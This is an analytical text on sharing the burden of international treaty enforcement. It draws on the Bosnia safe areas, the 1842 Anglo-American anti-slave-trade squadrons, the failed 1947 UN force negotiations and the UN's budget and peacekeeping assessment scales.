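The calculation also assumes that the patrols succeed or fail independently. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the violator has obtained the patrol schedule and can avoid every ship, the chance of detection cannot rise above 60 per cent. Making patrols unpredictable is therefore useful in itself. Similarly, the UN commander in Bosnia wanted to keep the exact criteria for using air strikes secret because publishing them could encourage hostile acts just below the threshold.

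### Honest disagreement and how a state can exploit it

In the example, everyone knew that a patrol had a 0.1 chance of success. Real planners have to estimate it, and a small difference has a large effect:

| Chance that one patrol catches the violation | Patrols needed for a chance of at least 0.5 | Patrols needed for a chance of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 32 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 16 |
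| 0.15 | 5 | 10 |

Testing would give only a rough estimate of the chance that a patrol catches a smuggling run. Suppose that the states stage twenty mock runs, with one patrol looking for each, and that the true chance is 0.1. The patrols have a 39 per cent probability of catching at most one run, which suggests a chance of 0.05 or lower. They have a 32 per cent probability of catching three or more, which suggests at least 0.15. Two competent teams could easily run the same test and recommend forces that differ by a factor of two or three. The violator's gain from a breach is even harder to estimate, because nobody can stage a trial of it.

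A government that wants to pay less can take advantage of this without lying. Suppose each patrol costs $10 million and the government has agreed to pay a quarter of the total. If the states assume that each patrol has a 0.1 chance of catching a violation, and want an overall chance of at least 0.8, they need sixteen patrols and the government owes $40 million. If it persuades them that 0.15 and 0.5 are more realistic, they need five patrols and it owes $12.5 million. Both of its figures are defensible. But if the original figures were right, five patrols have only a 0.41 chance of catching the violation, which is too low to enforce the treaty.

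This kind of free-riding is hard to see because the total is too small even though no state falls short of its share. It may also suit all the governments that pay, since a smaller force reduces everyone's bill. The three states that bought 60 units of enforcement when they needed 100 would have had good reason to look for an expert who considered 60 enough.

It is just as easy to exaggerate the force required. A state that will contribute nothing can demand a huge force without having to supply any of it, and a planner who expects to be blamed for failure has reason to ask for more than is needed. A low estimate is therefore not by itself evidence of bad faith. It is more suspicious when a government supports both an ambitious goal and a small force, or when its assumptions become more optimistic after it learns what its share will be. States can make estimates harder to distort by agreeing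 on the assumptions before they decide what each will contribute. They can also ask anyone who proposes a smaller force to say which task that force would not perform.

### The safe areas in Bosnia

When war broke out in Bosnia in April 1992, the Security Council could agree on little beyond relieving the suffering, containing the fighting and encouraging peace talks. It gave the UN Protection Force, UNPROFOR, a growing list of duties. According to the United Nations' Srebrenica report, Council members with troops on the ground resisted any mandate that would bring them into direct conflict with the Serbs, while members that favoured stronger action but had no troops there pressed for such a mandate. Their compromises gave UNPROFOR a mandate that required more than the force could do.

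In April 1993 Serb commanders gave Srebrenica two days to surrender, and the UN Security Council responded by declaring it a safe area. In early May the Council considered adding Sarajevo, Tuzla, Zepa, Gorazde and Bihac. An adviser to Boutros-Ghali warned that UNPROFOR would need at least a brigade in each town and that the Secretary-General did not have the means. At 5,000 soldiers to a brigade, six towns would have required 30,000. The Council added the five towns anyway and authorised 50 more unarmed observers.

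On 4 June the Council went further and instructed UNPROFOR to deter attacks on the safe areas. France, Russia, Spain, Britain and the United States sponsored the resolution, and Pakistan and Venezuela abstained. The drafters had avoided the words "protect" and "defend", but the Russian delegate said that UN forces would use all necessary means to stop any attack. The Council chose this task before it had an agreed estimate of the force required, and Venezuela's delegate objected that it was voting without waiting for the Secretary-General's opinion.

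UN officials told the sponsors that the plan required about 32,000 additional ground troops, and the estimate was unwelcome. The British ambassador led the opposition and argued for something closer to the light French version, with about 5,000. In his formal report of 14 June, Boutros-Ghali gave a figure for each approach. UNPROFOR's commander thought that deterring attacks through strength would take about 34,000 more troops. A "light option" of about 7,600, relying on the threat of air strikes, could make a start but could not guarantee the defence of the towns. Four days later the Council authorised the light option.

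There was a serious case for the light option. Its supporters regarded the safe areas as a temporary measure until a peace settlement, and Srebrenica had been fairly quiet since the Canadians arrived. The threat of air strikes probably contributed to a Serb withdrawal from the mountains above Sarajevo in August 1993, and in February 1994 it helped bring about an agreement to remove heavy weapons from around the city. But air power was a poor substitute for the missing soldiers, because it put the soldiers who were there at risk. When aircraft defended UN personnel in Gorazde in 1994, the Serbs detained many UN staff.

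More troubling, the estimate fell to 7,600 to match the number of troops the UN expected to get, not because anyone had found an easier way to do the job. Boutros-Ghali explained in his May 1994 report that he had taken account of the troops and equipment that UNPROFOR could realistically expect to receive. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Calls for at Least 7,500 Troops for Bosnia Safe Areas* (1993) had reported at the time that the UN needed 34,000 troops but knew it could not recruit them.

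Even the smaller number was slow to arrive. None of the sponsors offered more troops at first, though France and Britain later sent some. The Secretary-General reminded the Council in a further report that the last of the 7,600 had come a year late (United Nations, 1994). UNPROFOR had no more than eight observers in Gorazde when the Serbs attacked in March 1994, so it could only watch. UNPROFOR's commander ordered part of a Nordic battalion to replace the Canadians in Srebrenica, but the battalion's commander refused on instructions from the Swedish government. The Canadians stayed until Dutch soldiers replaced them in January 1994.

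The light option included no extra troops for Srebrenica, where UNPROFOR usually had two or three infantry companies, or a few hundred soldiers. UNPROFOR reported that the Canadian force was sufficient for its tasks. That judgement was reasonable as long as nobody launched a serious attack, but a quiet period cannot show whether a force is large enough to deter an enemy who has not yet decided to attack. Srebrenica fell in July 1995, and Serb forces executed thousands of men and boys within days. At a conference of former officials, peacekeepers and survivors twenty years later, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) found sharp disconnects between the policy-makers in New York, the soldiers on the ground and the people they were supposed to protect.

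Even 34,000 more troops might not have saved Srebrenica. By mid-1995 UNPROFOR had more than 30,000 troops in Bosnia, but they had many other duties and few were in the town. A full brigade there would have been much harder to overrun, but it would have had to enter and get its supplies through territory held by the Serbs, who had delayed the Dutch battalion for months. The larger estimate therefore depended on access that the Serbs might not have allowed.

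It is also hard to say who was free-riding. Britain argued for a small force, but it already had soldiers in Bosnia and reason to fear for them, and by 1995 it and France were the largest contributors. France had 6,300 troops in UNPROFOR in June 1993, and its delegate told the Council that his country would not accept lessons in morality from anyone. Some governments that wanted stronger action offered troops, including Pakistan, Turkey and several other members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, but UN officials hesitated because they did not expect the Serbs to let those troops deploy. The charge of free-riding best fits the resolution's sponsors as a group, because they voted for a task, were told what it would require, and at first offered no additional soldiers.

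### Holding back a mandate until states pledge troops

In 2000 Kofi Annan, Boutros-Ghali's successor, asked a panel under the former Algerian foreign minister Lakhdar Brahimi to review UN peace operations. Its report, published with the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000), makes two recommendations that apply closely to Bosnia. The first is that UN officials should stop trimming their estimates to what they think the Council will accept, because this sets the mission up to fail and leaves them to take the blame. The second is that the Council should leave any resolution authorising a large force in draft until member states have firmly committed the troops. The panel argued that sending a partial force raises and then dashes the hopes of the people it is meant to help.

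Under the proposal, no government deploys troops until the pledges reach the required total, so a government can promise troops without fearing that they will end up in a force that is too small. The panel did not spell out this advantage.

The two recommendations depend on each other. If the Council had followed only the second in June 1993, it could have reduced the requirement to 7,600, collected pledges for that number and approved the same inadequate force while still complying with the recommendation. The rule might even make the Council more tempted to lower the estimate, because that would be the quickest way to get a resolution adopted.

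The main objection to keeping a resolution in draft until enough troops are pledged is that people may die while governments decide. Brahimi's panel itself considered the first six to twelve weeks after a ceasefire the most critical for a new mission. It wanted the UN to deploy complex missions within 90 days of a resolution, but those 90 days would not begin while the resolution was still in draft. According to the Stimson Center's *The Brahimi Report and the Future of UN Peace Operations* (2003), some Council members also worried that political support might disappear during the wait. A government whose troops were needed to complete the total could also use the delay to demand concessions.

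The Security Council declined to leave its resolutions in draft and adopted a compromise in November 2000. The United Nations' *Resolution 1327 (2000) Adopted Unanimously* (2000) allows the Council to give the Secretary-General a planning mandate to prepare a mission and look for troops. The Council undertook to request the next phase, implementation, only when he had firm commitments of enough trained and equipped personnel. It had already used a similar sequence to set up its mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1999. This approach lets the political decision stand while giving governments a chance to discover a shortage before the troops leave home.

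The panel's call for frank estimates had at least one early success. In late 2001 Annan and Brahimi, by then his envoy for Afghanistan, told the Council that the country was too dangerous for UN peacekeepers, and the Council agreed. But advice to send nobody is easy to accept, because no government has to supply soldiers. A request for 34,000 troops when members are prepared to supply 7,600 is a harder test of the panel's recommendation.

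The compromise also did not eliminate the gap between a mission's authorised strength, the largest number of personnel it may have, and its deployed strength, the number actually present. The Council's commitment applied to the UN's own peacekeeping operations, and the Council can still authorise other states to send a force that nobody has promised to fill. For example, the first of the recent missions to Haiti, which the UN did not run, never reached half its planned size.

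## Writing force sizes into treaties, with the cases of 1842 and 1947

The Haiti mission could stay so small because no government was obliged to send it personnel. A treaty can create that obligation by stating how large a force each party must provide. Britain and the United States did this in an 1842 treaty, for their naval patrols against the slave trade. In 1947 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council tried and failed to agree on the forces they would hold ready for the Council.

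### Eighty guns off Africa

Britain and the United States had both outlawed the slave trade early in the nineteenth century, but smugglers still carried captives from West Africa to Cuba and Brazil. According to American Heritage's *Patrolling The Middle Passage* (2024), by 1840 Britain had treaties with every other major maritime power except the United States, which refused to sign one. The treaties let each navy search the other's merchant ships and seize slave ships. Before the War of 1812, British officers had boarded American ships and forced sailors into the Royal Navy, and the US government insisted that only American warships should examine ships under the American flag.

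Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, and Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, worked around this refusal in *The Webster-Ashburton Treaty*, which they signed on 9 August 1842. In Article VIII each country promised to keep "a sufficient and adequate squadron" on the African coast, carrying at least eighty guns in all. The squadrons would be independent, and each would enforce its own country's laws. The two governments also promised to give their officers orders that would let them cooperate when necessary, and to send each other copies. The article ran for five years from 13 October 1842, when the two sides exchanged ratifications, and then until either wished to end it.

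Slavers seldom fought, so guns were a less sensible measure for a squadron sent to catch them than for a fleet that expects to fight another fleet. Slavers relied on speed and deception, and once caught they surrendered to an eight-gun schooner as readily as to a large frigate. Either ten eight-gun schooners or two forty-gun frigates would satisfy the treaty, but American Heritage points out that the schooners could patrol five times as much coast. Commodore Isaac Mayo, who led the American squadron in the 1850s, thought his flagship, the frigate *Constitution*, poorly suited to the work. According to the USS Constitution Museum's *U.S. Navy Africa Squadron (1853-1855)*, he reported that its size and heavy guns were ineffective and that its huge rig gave slavers plenty of warning.

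According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Anti-Slave Trade Patrols*, the first American squadron under the treaty had four ships: a frigate, two sloops of war and a schooner. In 1848 it had five. From 1842 to 1857 the American squadron averaged four ships and the British eighteen. Except during the Crimean War, Britain always sent far more than the treaty required, while the American squadron seldom had much more than the required eighty guns and often had well below that. Even when the Americans had all eighty guns, they had far fewer ships than the British to search a very long coast.

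A count of ships would still have overstated the American contribution, because the American ships spent so little time on patrol. Their base was in the Cape Verde Islands, about 800 miles from the slave markets of the Gallinas River and more than 2,000 miles from the Congo. The British had bases at Sierra Leone, next to the Gallinas, and on the island of Fernando Po. The American brig *Truxtun* was with the squadron for 468 days in the mid-1840s and spent 181 of them, or 39 per cent, cruising on station. If all four ships in an average squadron did the same, fewer than two were on patrol at any one time.

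The distant base was partly meant to protect crews' health. Doctors then thought that damp coastal air caused malaria, so keeping crews offshore seemed the best protection. Small British ships worked close to the shore and sent boats up the rivers, and often lost many men to disease. None of this extra risk counted towards Britain's obligation, which it could have met by keeping eighty guns a safe distance out to sea.

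British ships could not make up for the missing American ones either, because a slaver that raised the American flag could usually expect a British captain to leave it alone. Spanish and Latin American owners therefore registered their ships in the United States and kept a second set of papers to show to American warships. As with export controls, the weakest enforcer mattered most. In 1848 the crew of the American ship *Mary Ann* realised that their captain meant to buy slaves. They put him ashore and sailed down the coast to surrender to the US Navy, but could not find any of its ships and had to go home to New York.

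Officers on patrol knew they could close the gap by having one British and one American warship cruise together. The American captain could deal with ships flying the American flag, and the British captain with most of the others. In 1845 boats from the *Truxtun* joined HMS *Ardent* in a raid up the River Pongo and brought back one American slaver and one Spanish one. American officers asked permission to make joint cruises routine, but Washington discouraged the idea, although Article VIII committed it to issue orders for effective cooperation. More cooperation would probably have achieved more than extra guns, but it was harder to quantify.

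### Who could say that a squadron was inadequate?

The 1842 treaty also settled a land border and provided for two commissioners, one from each country, to mark the line and report jointly. But it gave nobody the job of inspecting the squadrons or deciding whether they were "sufficient and adequate". The governments exchanged copies of their orders, which could show what Washington had told its captains to do, but not how many ships were on the coast. The American orders put protecting trade and Liberia, the American-sponsored colony for freed slaves, ahead of hunting slavers. A ship could therefore count towards the eighty guns while its captain concentrated on protecting trade or Liberia.

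The eighty guns were legally a minimum, so a squadron could carry them and still be inadequate. But a figure is easier to argue about than a word like "adequate", and American Heritage treats the eighty guns as a quota. A government that met it had a ready answer to complaints. When the Americans fell below it, the treaty prescribed no penalty. Britain could protest, but if it pressed too hard after October 1847, the United States could lawfully have given notice and withdrawn its ships, which would have made slavers under the American flag safer. When British diplomats raised a related grievance, that American warships were boarding British merchant ships while Washington denied Britain the same right, the Americans changed the subject.

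The United States was probably not free-riding. American Heritage blames Southern congressmen, who wanted to protect every part of slavery and encouraged the Navy Department to drag its feet. A government under that pressure is unlikely to have sent a larger squadron if the British had stopped patrolling. The treaty may even have increased the American contribution, since US patrols had been sporadic before 1842 and the squadron then became permanent. Patrolling also gave the United States a private benefit, because it could claim to be policing its own flag and had a better argument for keeping British officers off its ships.

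### Better patrols, and then permission to search

Between 1844 and 1861 the American squadron intercepted 36 suspected slavers, 15 of them in the last two years. The rate rose from about 1.4 a year to 7.5. The historian Donald Canney, whose book the USS Constitution Museum cites, attributes the increase to the arrival of steamships, which began to replace sailing ships, and to the squadron's move from Cape Verde to Luanda in Angola, much nearer to the slavers. A count of the squadron's guns would not have reflected either improvement.

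The new base probably mattered as well as the steam engines. The Naval History and Heritage Command and American Heritage together describe seven captures by American warships in 1860, four by steamers and three by sailing ships. But there were also more slavers to catch, because demand from Latin America had increased the trade in the 1850s. At least a hundred slavers sailed from New York in the twenty months to August 1860, so 15 interceptions in two years is a small number.

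In 1861 the United States recalled the squadron to fight in the Civil War and gave up its objection to British searches. A new treaty in 1862 let each navy search the other country's merchant ships within 200 miles of Africa and within about 90 miles of Cuba. The Royal Navy could now do more off Cuba, and by about 1870 no slave ships could be found there. The museum also credits effective legal enforcement and changing attitudes in Spain. Still, the United States probably did more for enforcement by letting British officers aboard its ships than it had done in nineteen years of sending its own squadron, although a count of ships or guns would not have included that contribution.

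### Requiring effort or requiring results

The eighty-gun requirement is an input standard, which sets the effort a state must make. A results standard would specify what that effort must achieve, such as halving the number of captives reaching Cuba. A government controls its own navy but not smugglers, so it has little excuse for missing an input standard. However, it can meet that standard without doing much good.

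Some inputs track the work of enforcement much more closely than others. Britain and the United States could have counted ship-days, each meaning one ship on patrol for one day, instead of guns. At the *Truxtun*'s rate, a squadron of four ships supplied about 565 ship-days a year. A nearer base that let each ship spend 60 per cent of its time on patrol would have raised the total to 876. A treaty that required ship-days would therefore have given a government a reason to move its base years earlier, which the requirement for guns did not.

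Even ship-days don't measure whether a captain is looking for slavers or what happens to those he catches. Of the 36 crews that the Americans captured, only 19 went to court, and the courts convicted very few people. Former owners often used front men to buy back ships that the courts had confiscated, and more patrols could do little to prevent this.

A target for results would bring its own problems, because results are hard to measure and easy to misread. In an invented example, 100 slavers sail in one year and patrols catch 10. The risk then frightens off so many captains that only 40 sail the following year, and patrols catch 6. Captures have fallen by 40 per cent, but the share of slavers caught has risen from 10 to 15 per cent and the number that escape has dropped from 90 to 34. If a treaty had required a minimum number of captures, the patrols might have breached it in the second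 year, even though they were more effective.

Counting the captives who reached Cuba would avoid this mistake, but smugglers hid their cargoes, and two navies working on the same coast could each blame the other for the total. The officers' reports were also unreliable. Mayo wrongly reported in 1855 that the slave trade seemed to be declining. In the 1840s another American commodore reported that his country's flag had disappeared from the trade, while slavers were still raising it whenever no American warship was near.

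It therefore makes sense for a treaty to require a certain effort from states and to use results to judge whether it is the right kind. If slavers keep escaping under one flag, the parties can change what they count. The end of the first five years would have been a good time for Britain and the United States to do this, but their treaty did not require a review.

### The force the United Nations planned

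Article 43 of the UN Charter left the number and type of each member's forces to agreements that the Security Council would negotiate. In February 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of senior officers from the five permanent members, to study the question. A year later the Council gave the committee until 30 April 1947 to recommend basic principles. The United Nations' *Article 43* reprints the committee's report, which has 41 articles.

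The officers agreed that members would provide their best trained and equipped units and keep them supplied. Each government would command its own contingent until the Council called for it. They also agreed that the permanent members would provide most of the force at first, and that states unable to send troops could offer facilities instead. Nobody would urge a member to enlarge its armed forces or create a new branch of them to contribute.

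The United States asked for early consideration of the report, and the Council opened its debate on 4 June 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Meeting*, 1947). It considered the agreed articles first and provisionally adopted 25 of the 41 before the end of the month. It then turned to Article 11 of the report, on how much each permanent member should contribute.

### Equal or comparable contributions

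The Soviet Union wanted each of the five powers to provide the same number of land, sea and air forces. The other four wanted contributions that were "comparable" overall but could differ widely in their mix, so that a naval power could send mostly ships and a land power mostly soldiers.

In a hypothetical case, state P can spare 2 divisions and 20 warships, while state Q can spare 12 divisions and 2 warships.

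| | P provides | Q provides | Joint force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything each can spare | 2 divisions, 20 warships | 12 divisions, 2 warships | 14 divisions, 22 warships |
| Equal numbers in each branch | 2 divisions, 2 warships | 2 divisions, 2 warships | 4 divisions, 4 warships |

Suppose state P can spare 2 divisions and 20 warships, and state Q can spare 12 divisions and 2 warships. If neither has to build new forces, equality limits each branch to what the weaker state can spare, so 10 divisions and 18 warships stay at home. Comparable contributions make the larger force possible, but somebody has to decide how many warships a division is worth. If it is worth one, P gives the equivalent of 22 warships and Q gives 14. If it is worth three, P gives 26 and Q gives 38. The contributions are equal only if a division is worth 1.8 warships. The text that the four powers supported did not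 give a rate or a method for finding one, so each power could have kept claiming that it was doing more than the others.

At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1947), on 6 June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko argued that none of the five powers should have a privileged position in the force, because the Charter gave them equal rights and a shared responsibility for peace. If one state supplied most of the aircraft and another most of the ships, he said, some states would dominate, and powerful states might use the force for their own purposes. He rejected the claim that equal contingents would be less effective, and said they would even have an advantage, because the Council would have the same forces available on the territory of each of the five powers.

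He also argued that all five could supply equal shares. With Germany and Japan defeated, and the General Assembly calling for a general reduction of armaments, he said the Council needed only a relatively small force, so militarily weaker powers would not find an equal share very difficult to provide. If one of them lacked aircraft, for example, it could ask the Council for an exception. But each permanent member could veto the Council's decision, so a country with few aircraft would have needed Soviet consent to send more soldiers instead.

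### Five powers estimate the total

The size of the whole force now depended on how the powers would share it, because the Soviet Union had accepted the committee's articles on total strength only on condition that the others accept equal contributions. The agreed text did little to settle the size. It called for a force just strong enough to take prompt action "in any part of the world", which is about as vague as "sufficient and adequate".

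On 25 June the Council asked the committee for a provisional estimate of the total, and received an answer five days later. *Estimates of Police Force for U.N.O*, a newspaper report from the time on Papers Past, gives the main American and British figures.

| Delegation | Position on 30 June 1947 |
|---|---|
| United States | 20 divisions and 3,800 combat aircraft |
| Britain | 8 to 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft |
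| China | Agreed with Britain |
| France | Submitted its own estimate |
| Soviet Union | Declined to give figures until the Council settled the principles |

The United States also wanted 3 battleships, 6 aircraft carriers, 15 cruisers, 84 destroyers and 90 submarines. It asked for about twice as many divisions as Britain did and three times as many aircraft. Differences in method can produce gaps this large, as they did in the Bosnian estimates, but these figures were also weak because nobody had said whom the force might have to fight.

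The Council could not agree on Article 11 and never reached the other disputed articles. It adjourned the discussion on 15 July and did not take it up again. By the end of that month all five delegations, including the Soviet one, had submitted estimates, as the committee's chairman reported a year later (Vasiliev (1948), in *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*). A subcommittee spent the rest of 1947 trying to reconcile them. In July 1948 the committee told the Council that it could not complete its work on the total until the Council settled the principles, which the Council had stopped discussing.

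### Was it the cost?

Cost does not seem to have been the main obstacle. If it had been, each government would have tried to reduce its own share, but the Soviet Union demanded to contribute as much as anyone else. Gromyko did complain of the burden that large armed forces placed on ordinary people, and he wanted a small force, which would have kept the Soviet share inexpensive. But the other four governments rejected that force even though it would have been inexpensive for them too.

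Concerns about committing troops and spending money did affect American planning. In September 1947 General Matthew Ridgway, who represented the US Army on the committee, explained the proposal to contribute only two divisions, totaling 50,000 to 60,000 troops (Ridgway (1947), in *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces*). He wanted to keep the number low because once the Council called for these troops, the United States could not use them elsewhere, even if its own interests required it. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit, 1996), part of the chiefs' official history, also describes a President and Congress too concerned with economy to provide the forces that the chiefs thought national policy required.

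If the June estimate still stood, two divisions would have been a tenth of the ground force the United States was recommending. Under the principle of comparable contributions, it could have made up the difference with ships and aircraft. Other countries would then have supplied most of the infantry, who usually suffer most of the casualties. Even if nobody planned it, contributions treated as comparable could have exposed very different numbers of people to danger.

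In his memorandum, Ridgway also gave control as his main reason for not going below two divisions. Two divisions form a corps, whose senior American commander would answer directly to Washington and be subject only to the operational control of an allied commander-in-chief. A single division would almost certainly serve under an intermediate foreign commander. If that officer were Russian, Ridgway expected him to show "a brutal disregard for the value of American lives". The American public might then force a withdrawal and bring down the whole operation.

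The Soviet Union had similar fears about Western troops. Britain and the United States wanted members to provide bases as well as forces, and France proposed much the same. Gromyko objected that the Charter did not mention bases and that such agreements would legalise the permanent stationing of foreign troops. The Soviet text would have kept each contingent within its own country's borders, or in former enemy territory, until the Council needed it.

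The Soviet Union had reason to worry despite its veto, which could have stopped the Council from sending the force anywhere but could not by itself have brought home troops who were already abroad. The choice between the Western and Soviet texts determined how a veto would affect those troops, and it had little to do with money. Under the Western text, the Council was to set the withdrawal dates after an operation, so any permanent member could have kept the troops in place by blocking a date. Under the Soviet text, the troops would have gone home within 30 to 90 days unless the Council decided otherwise, so any permanent member could have forced them to leave by blocking an extension.

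On some issues the Soviet Union sided with Western powers. It joined Britain and the United States in refusing to let members take back their contingents in a national emergency, as China and France wanted. Governments of every kind were reluctant to lose control of their troops. Mistrust between Washington and Moscow made the problem much worse, and Condit writes that by mid-1947 the US government had concluded that its attempts to collaborate with the Soviet Union had failed.

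The Korean War gives some further support to the explanation based on control. At the armistice, the United States had at least five times as many personnel in Korea as Ridgway had recommended for the UN force. It had no obligation to send them, but they served under an American commander. The comparison isn't conclusive, because governments will do more to stop an actual invasion than they will promise to do about a hypothetical one. But a country willing to spend so much in 1950 seems unlikely to have rejected the Soviet formula in 1947 mainly to save money.

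### What an agreed number can do

Webster and Ashburton reached agreement by choosing a crude number, eighty guns, and leaving almost everything else open. This settled whether the United States would patrol. Later disputes were about the type of ship, the location of the base and the captains' orders, and much of the arguing took place inside the US Navy because Britain had no forum in which to press its case. In 1947 the five powers argued about what equality meant before they had a number. They identified the difficulties much more clearly than Webster and Ashburton had, but produced no force.

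Neither plan had an independent body to judge whether states contributed enough. Under the 1842 treaty, each government decided for itself whether its squadron was adequate. The Security Council would have supervised contributions under the 1947 plan, but the largest contributors would have been permanent members, who could have vetoed a finding that they had fallen short.

The United States faced few consequences for falling short of its agreed force off Africa. The shortfall harmed the captives whom slavers carried away under the American flag, and it hampered the British navy, which had to let suspicious ships pass. After 1947 no state had agreed to a contribution, so none could fall short of one. This has caused delays, since the UN Security Council often starts looking for troops after the fighting has begun.

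The eighty-gun clause had faults, but it kept an American squadron off Africa for nineteen years, which is more than the better-drafted articles of 1947 achieved. The two powers would have gained more from the clause if they had allowed for the possibility that guns were the wrong thing to count. They could have promised the eighty guns for two years, kept a joint record of where each ship had been and what it had caught, and then used that record to negotiate the next promise. The *Truxtun*'s 181 days on station would have been a good first entry in that record.

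## Dividing the money and collecting it

Paying in money avoids the problem Britain and the United States had with guns, because a dollar buys the same amount whichever state it comes from. The states still have to agree on each one's share, and someone has to collect the money. The United Nations has done both since 1946, and it has been more successful at agreeing on a formula for the shares than at collecting them.

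### From national income to a bill

The UN's regular budget, which pays for its permanent offices and staff, is $3.45 billion for 2026, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026). Peacekeeping has a separate, larger budget. The General Assembly sets each member's percentage of the regular budget every three years. Its resolution for 2025 to 2027, the United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses*, reaffirmed that members should pay "broadly according to capacity to pay". The 18-member Committee on Contributions calculates the percentages. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) describes the method, which has stayed the same since the scale for 2001 to 2003.

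The committee starts with gross national income, the total income of a country's residents, and converts it into dollars, usually at market exchange rates. It runs the calculation twice, once on the latest three years of data and once on the latest six, and averages the results. Using several years smooths out a single bad one, but it also means that a fast-growing country's payment is based on an income lower than its current one. A measure that included the money emigrants send home would be better in theory, but by June 2024 only 65 members had supplied that figure for 2022.

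For countries below the World Bank's line for high-income economies, the committee next subtracts 12.5 per cent of their foreign debt from each year's income. This assumes that they repay the debt over eight years. Repayment actually takes about 9.5 years on average, which would make the deduction about 10.5 per cent. Some committee members complain that most of this relief has gone to upper-middle-income countries, including some that lend large sums abroad.

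Countries whose income per head is below the world average, which was $11,473 in the six-year data, get a larger reduction. The reduction is 80 per cent at an income of zero and shrinks steadily to nothing at the average, so a country at half the average gets 40 per cent off. Countries above the average make up the difference, which adds 13.6 per cent to each one's share.

This makes a country's bill jump when its income per head crosses the threshold. Suppose a country's income per head rises from $11,000 to $12,000 while nothing changes elsewhere. Its income has grown by 9 per cent, but its bill rises by about 28 per cent, because it loses a reduction of about 3 per cent and starts paying the extra 13.6 per cent.

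Committee members also disagree about where the threshold should be. Almost a third of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, and critics want to concentrate it on poorer ones. If the committee used the World Bank's low-income threshold of $1,053, the adjustment would move only 0.13 percentage points between states, compared with 8.5 under the present rule in the same data. Defenders of the present threshold reply that countries already receive less relief as they grow richer, and that those that cross the threshold start paying for the relief others receive.

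Finally, the committee applies limits. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent, which came to $31,509 in 2024, and this floor raised the shares of 14 states. The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, pay at most 0.01 per cent each, and no member pays more than 22 per cent.

| Step, using data for 2017–2022 | Percentage points moved | Who pays less |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction for debt | 0.766 | 121 states |
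| Reduction for low income per head | 7.897 | 130 states |
| Ceiling for the least developed countries | 0.219 | 8 states |
| General ceiling of 22 per cent | 3.283 | The United States |

Under the 2022–2024 scale, most states above the income threshold paid about 30 per cent more than their share of world income. The extra made up for both the relief given to poorer countries and the amount the richest contributor was spared by the ceiling.

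### What a ceiling does

In an invented example, four states have 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of their combined income and agree that none will pay more than 40 per cent of a joint budget. The other three cover the largest state's excess of 10 percentage points in proportion to their incomes.

| | Largest | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Share of the budget with a 40% ceiling | 40 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
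| Change in the bill | −20% | +20% | +20% | +20% |

Under the ceiling, the largest state pays a fifth less, and each of the others, including the smallest, pays a fifth more. The others may still be better off accepting it. Suppose the budget is $100 million and the largest state values the arrangement at $45 million a year. It will refuse to pay $50 million but may agree to pay $40 million. The ceiling costs the other three $10 million between them, but if the largest state left, they would have to find another $40 million on top of that or accept less enforcement. A ceiling also limits how much of the budget is lost when the largest payer stops paying.

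The UN's ceiling saves the United States more than the 3.283 percentage points in the table, which come to about $113 million of the 2026 budget. The committee applied the ceiling before charging the United States anything for the low-income relief, so the figure leaves out what the country saves on that relief.

Cost shares also affect how much enforcement each state wants. In an earlier example, three states valued enforcement at 60, 30 and 10, and the best total for the group was 100 units. If they pay 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the cost of every unit, each wants exactly 100 units, because at that point its gain from one more unit equals its share of the cost. If the largest state's share is capped at 40 per cent, the shares become 40, 45 and 15 per cent. The largest state now wants 150 units, but the other two want only 67. If the budget needs everyone's consent, the group will probably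 buy about 67 units, hardly more than the 60 the largest state would have bought alone. A ceiling can therefore keep a large state in the arrangement and still leave the group with too little enforcement, because the states whose shares rise want a smaller budget.

### The peacekeeping scale

Each member's share of United Nations peacekeeping costs starts from its share of the regular budget. The General Assembly sorts members into levels, mainly by income per head, and members at most levels get a discount. The five permanent members of the Security Council cover the cost of the discounts in proportion to their regular budget shares. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) lists the results for every member.

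For UN peacekeeping, Singapore and Qatar get a 7.5 per cent discount on their regular budget rate, Greece 40 per cent, Hungary 60 per cent, Poland 70 per cent, India, Brazil and most other developing countries 80 per cent, and the least developed countries 90 per cent. Japan, Germany and most other rich states pay their regular rate. In 2025, the permanent members of the Security Council together pay 61.8 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, compared with 51.9 per cent of the regular budget, so each pays a rate about 19 per cent higher than its regular one.

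| State | Regular budget, 2025–2027 (%) | Peacekeeping, 2024 (%) | Peacekeeping, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.00 | 26.95 | 26.14 |
| China | 20.00 | 18.69 | 23.77 |
| Japan | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.93 |
| Germany | 5.69 | 6.11 | 5.69 |
| United Kingdom | 3.99 | 5.36 | 4.74 |
| France | 3.86 | 5.29 | 4.58 |
| Italy | 2.81 | 3.19 | 2.81 |
| Canada | 2.54 | 2.63 | 2.54 |
| Russia | 2.09 | 2.29 | 2.49 |
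| South Korea | 2.35 | 2.57 | 2.35 |

The peacekeeping rates for 2025 and 2027 differ from those for 2026 by no more than about 0.02 points. The permanent members' rates fall slightly each year because Czechia and Estonia are gradually losing their discounts. China's rate changed the most, rising five points in 2025. The UN calculates each member's bill by multiplying its rate by the cost of each mission. China's share of the mission in the Central African Republic for the first half of 2025 was $152.6 million before credits, according to the United Nations' *Peacekeeping Assessments*.

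A good argument for the surcharge is that each permanent member can veto a new mission, so it never has to pay for one it was determined to stop, while Japan and Germany may have to. The surcharge also makes it harder for the permanent members to order missions at other states' expense. But it gives them a reason to prefer small missions, and in 1993 they chose the light option for the safe areas in Bosnia.

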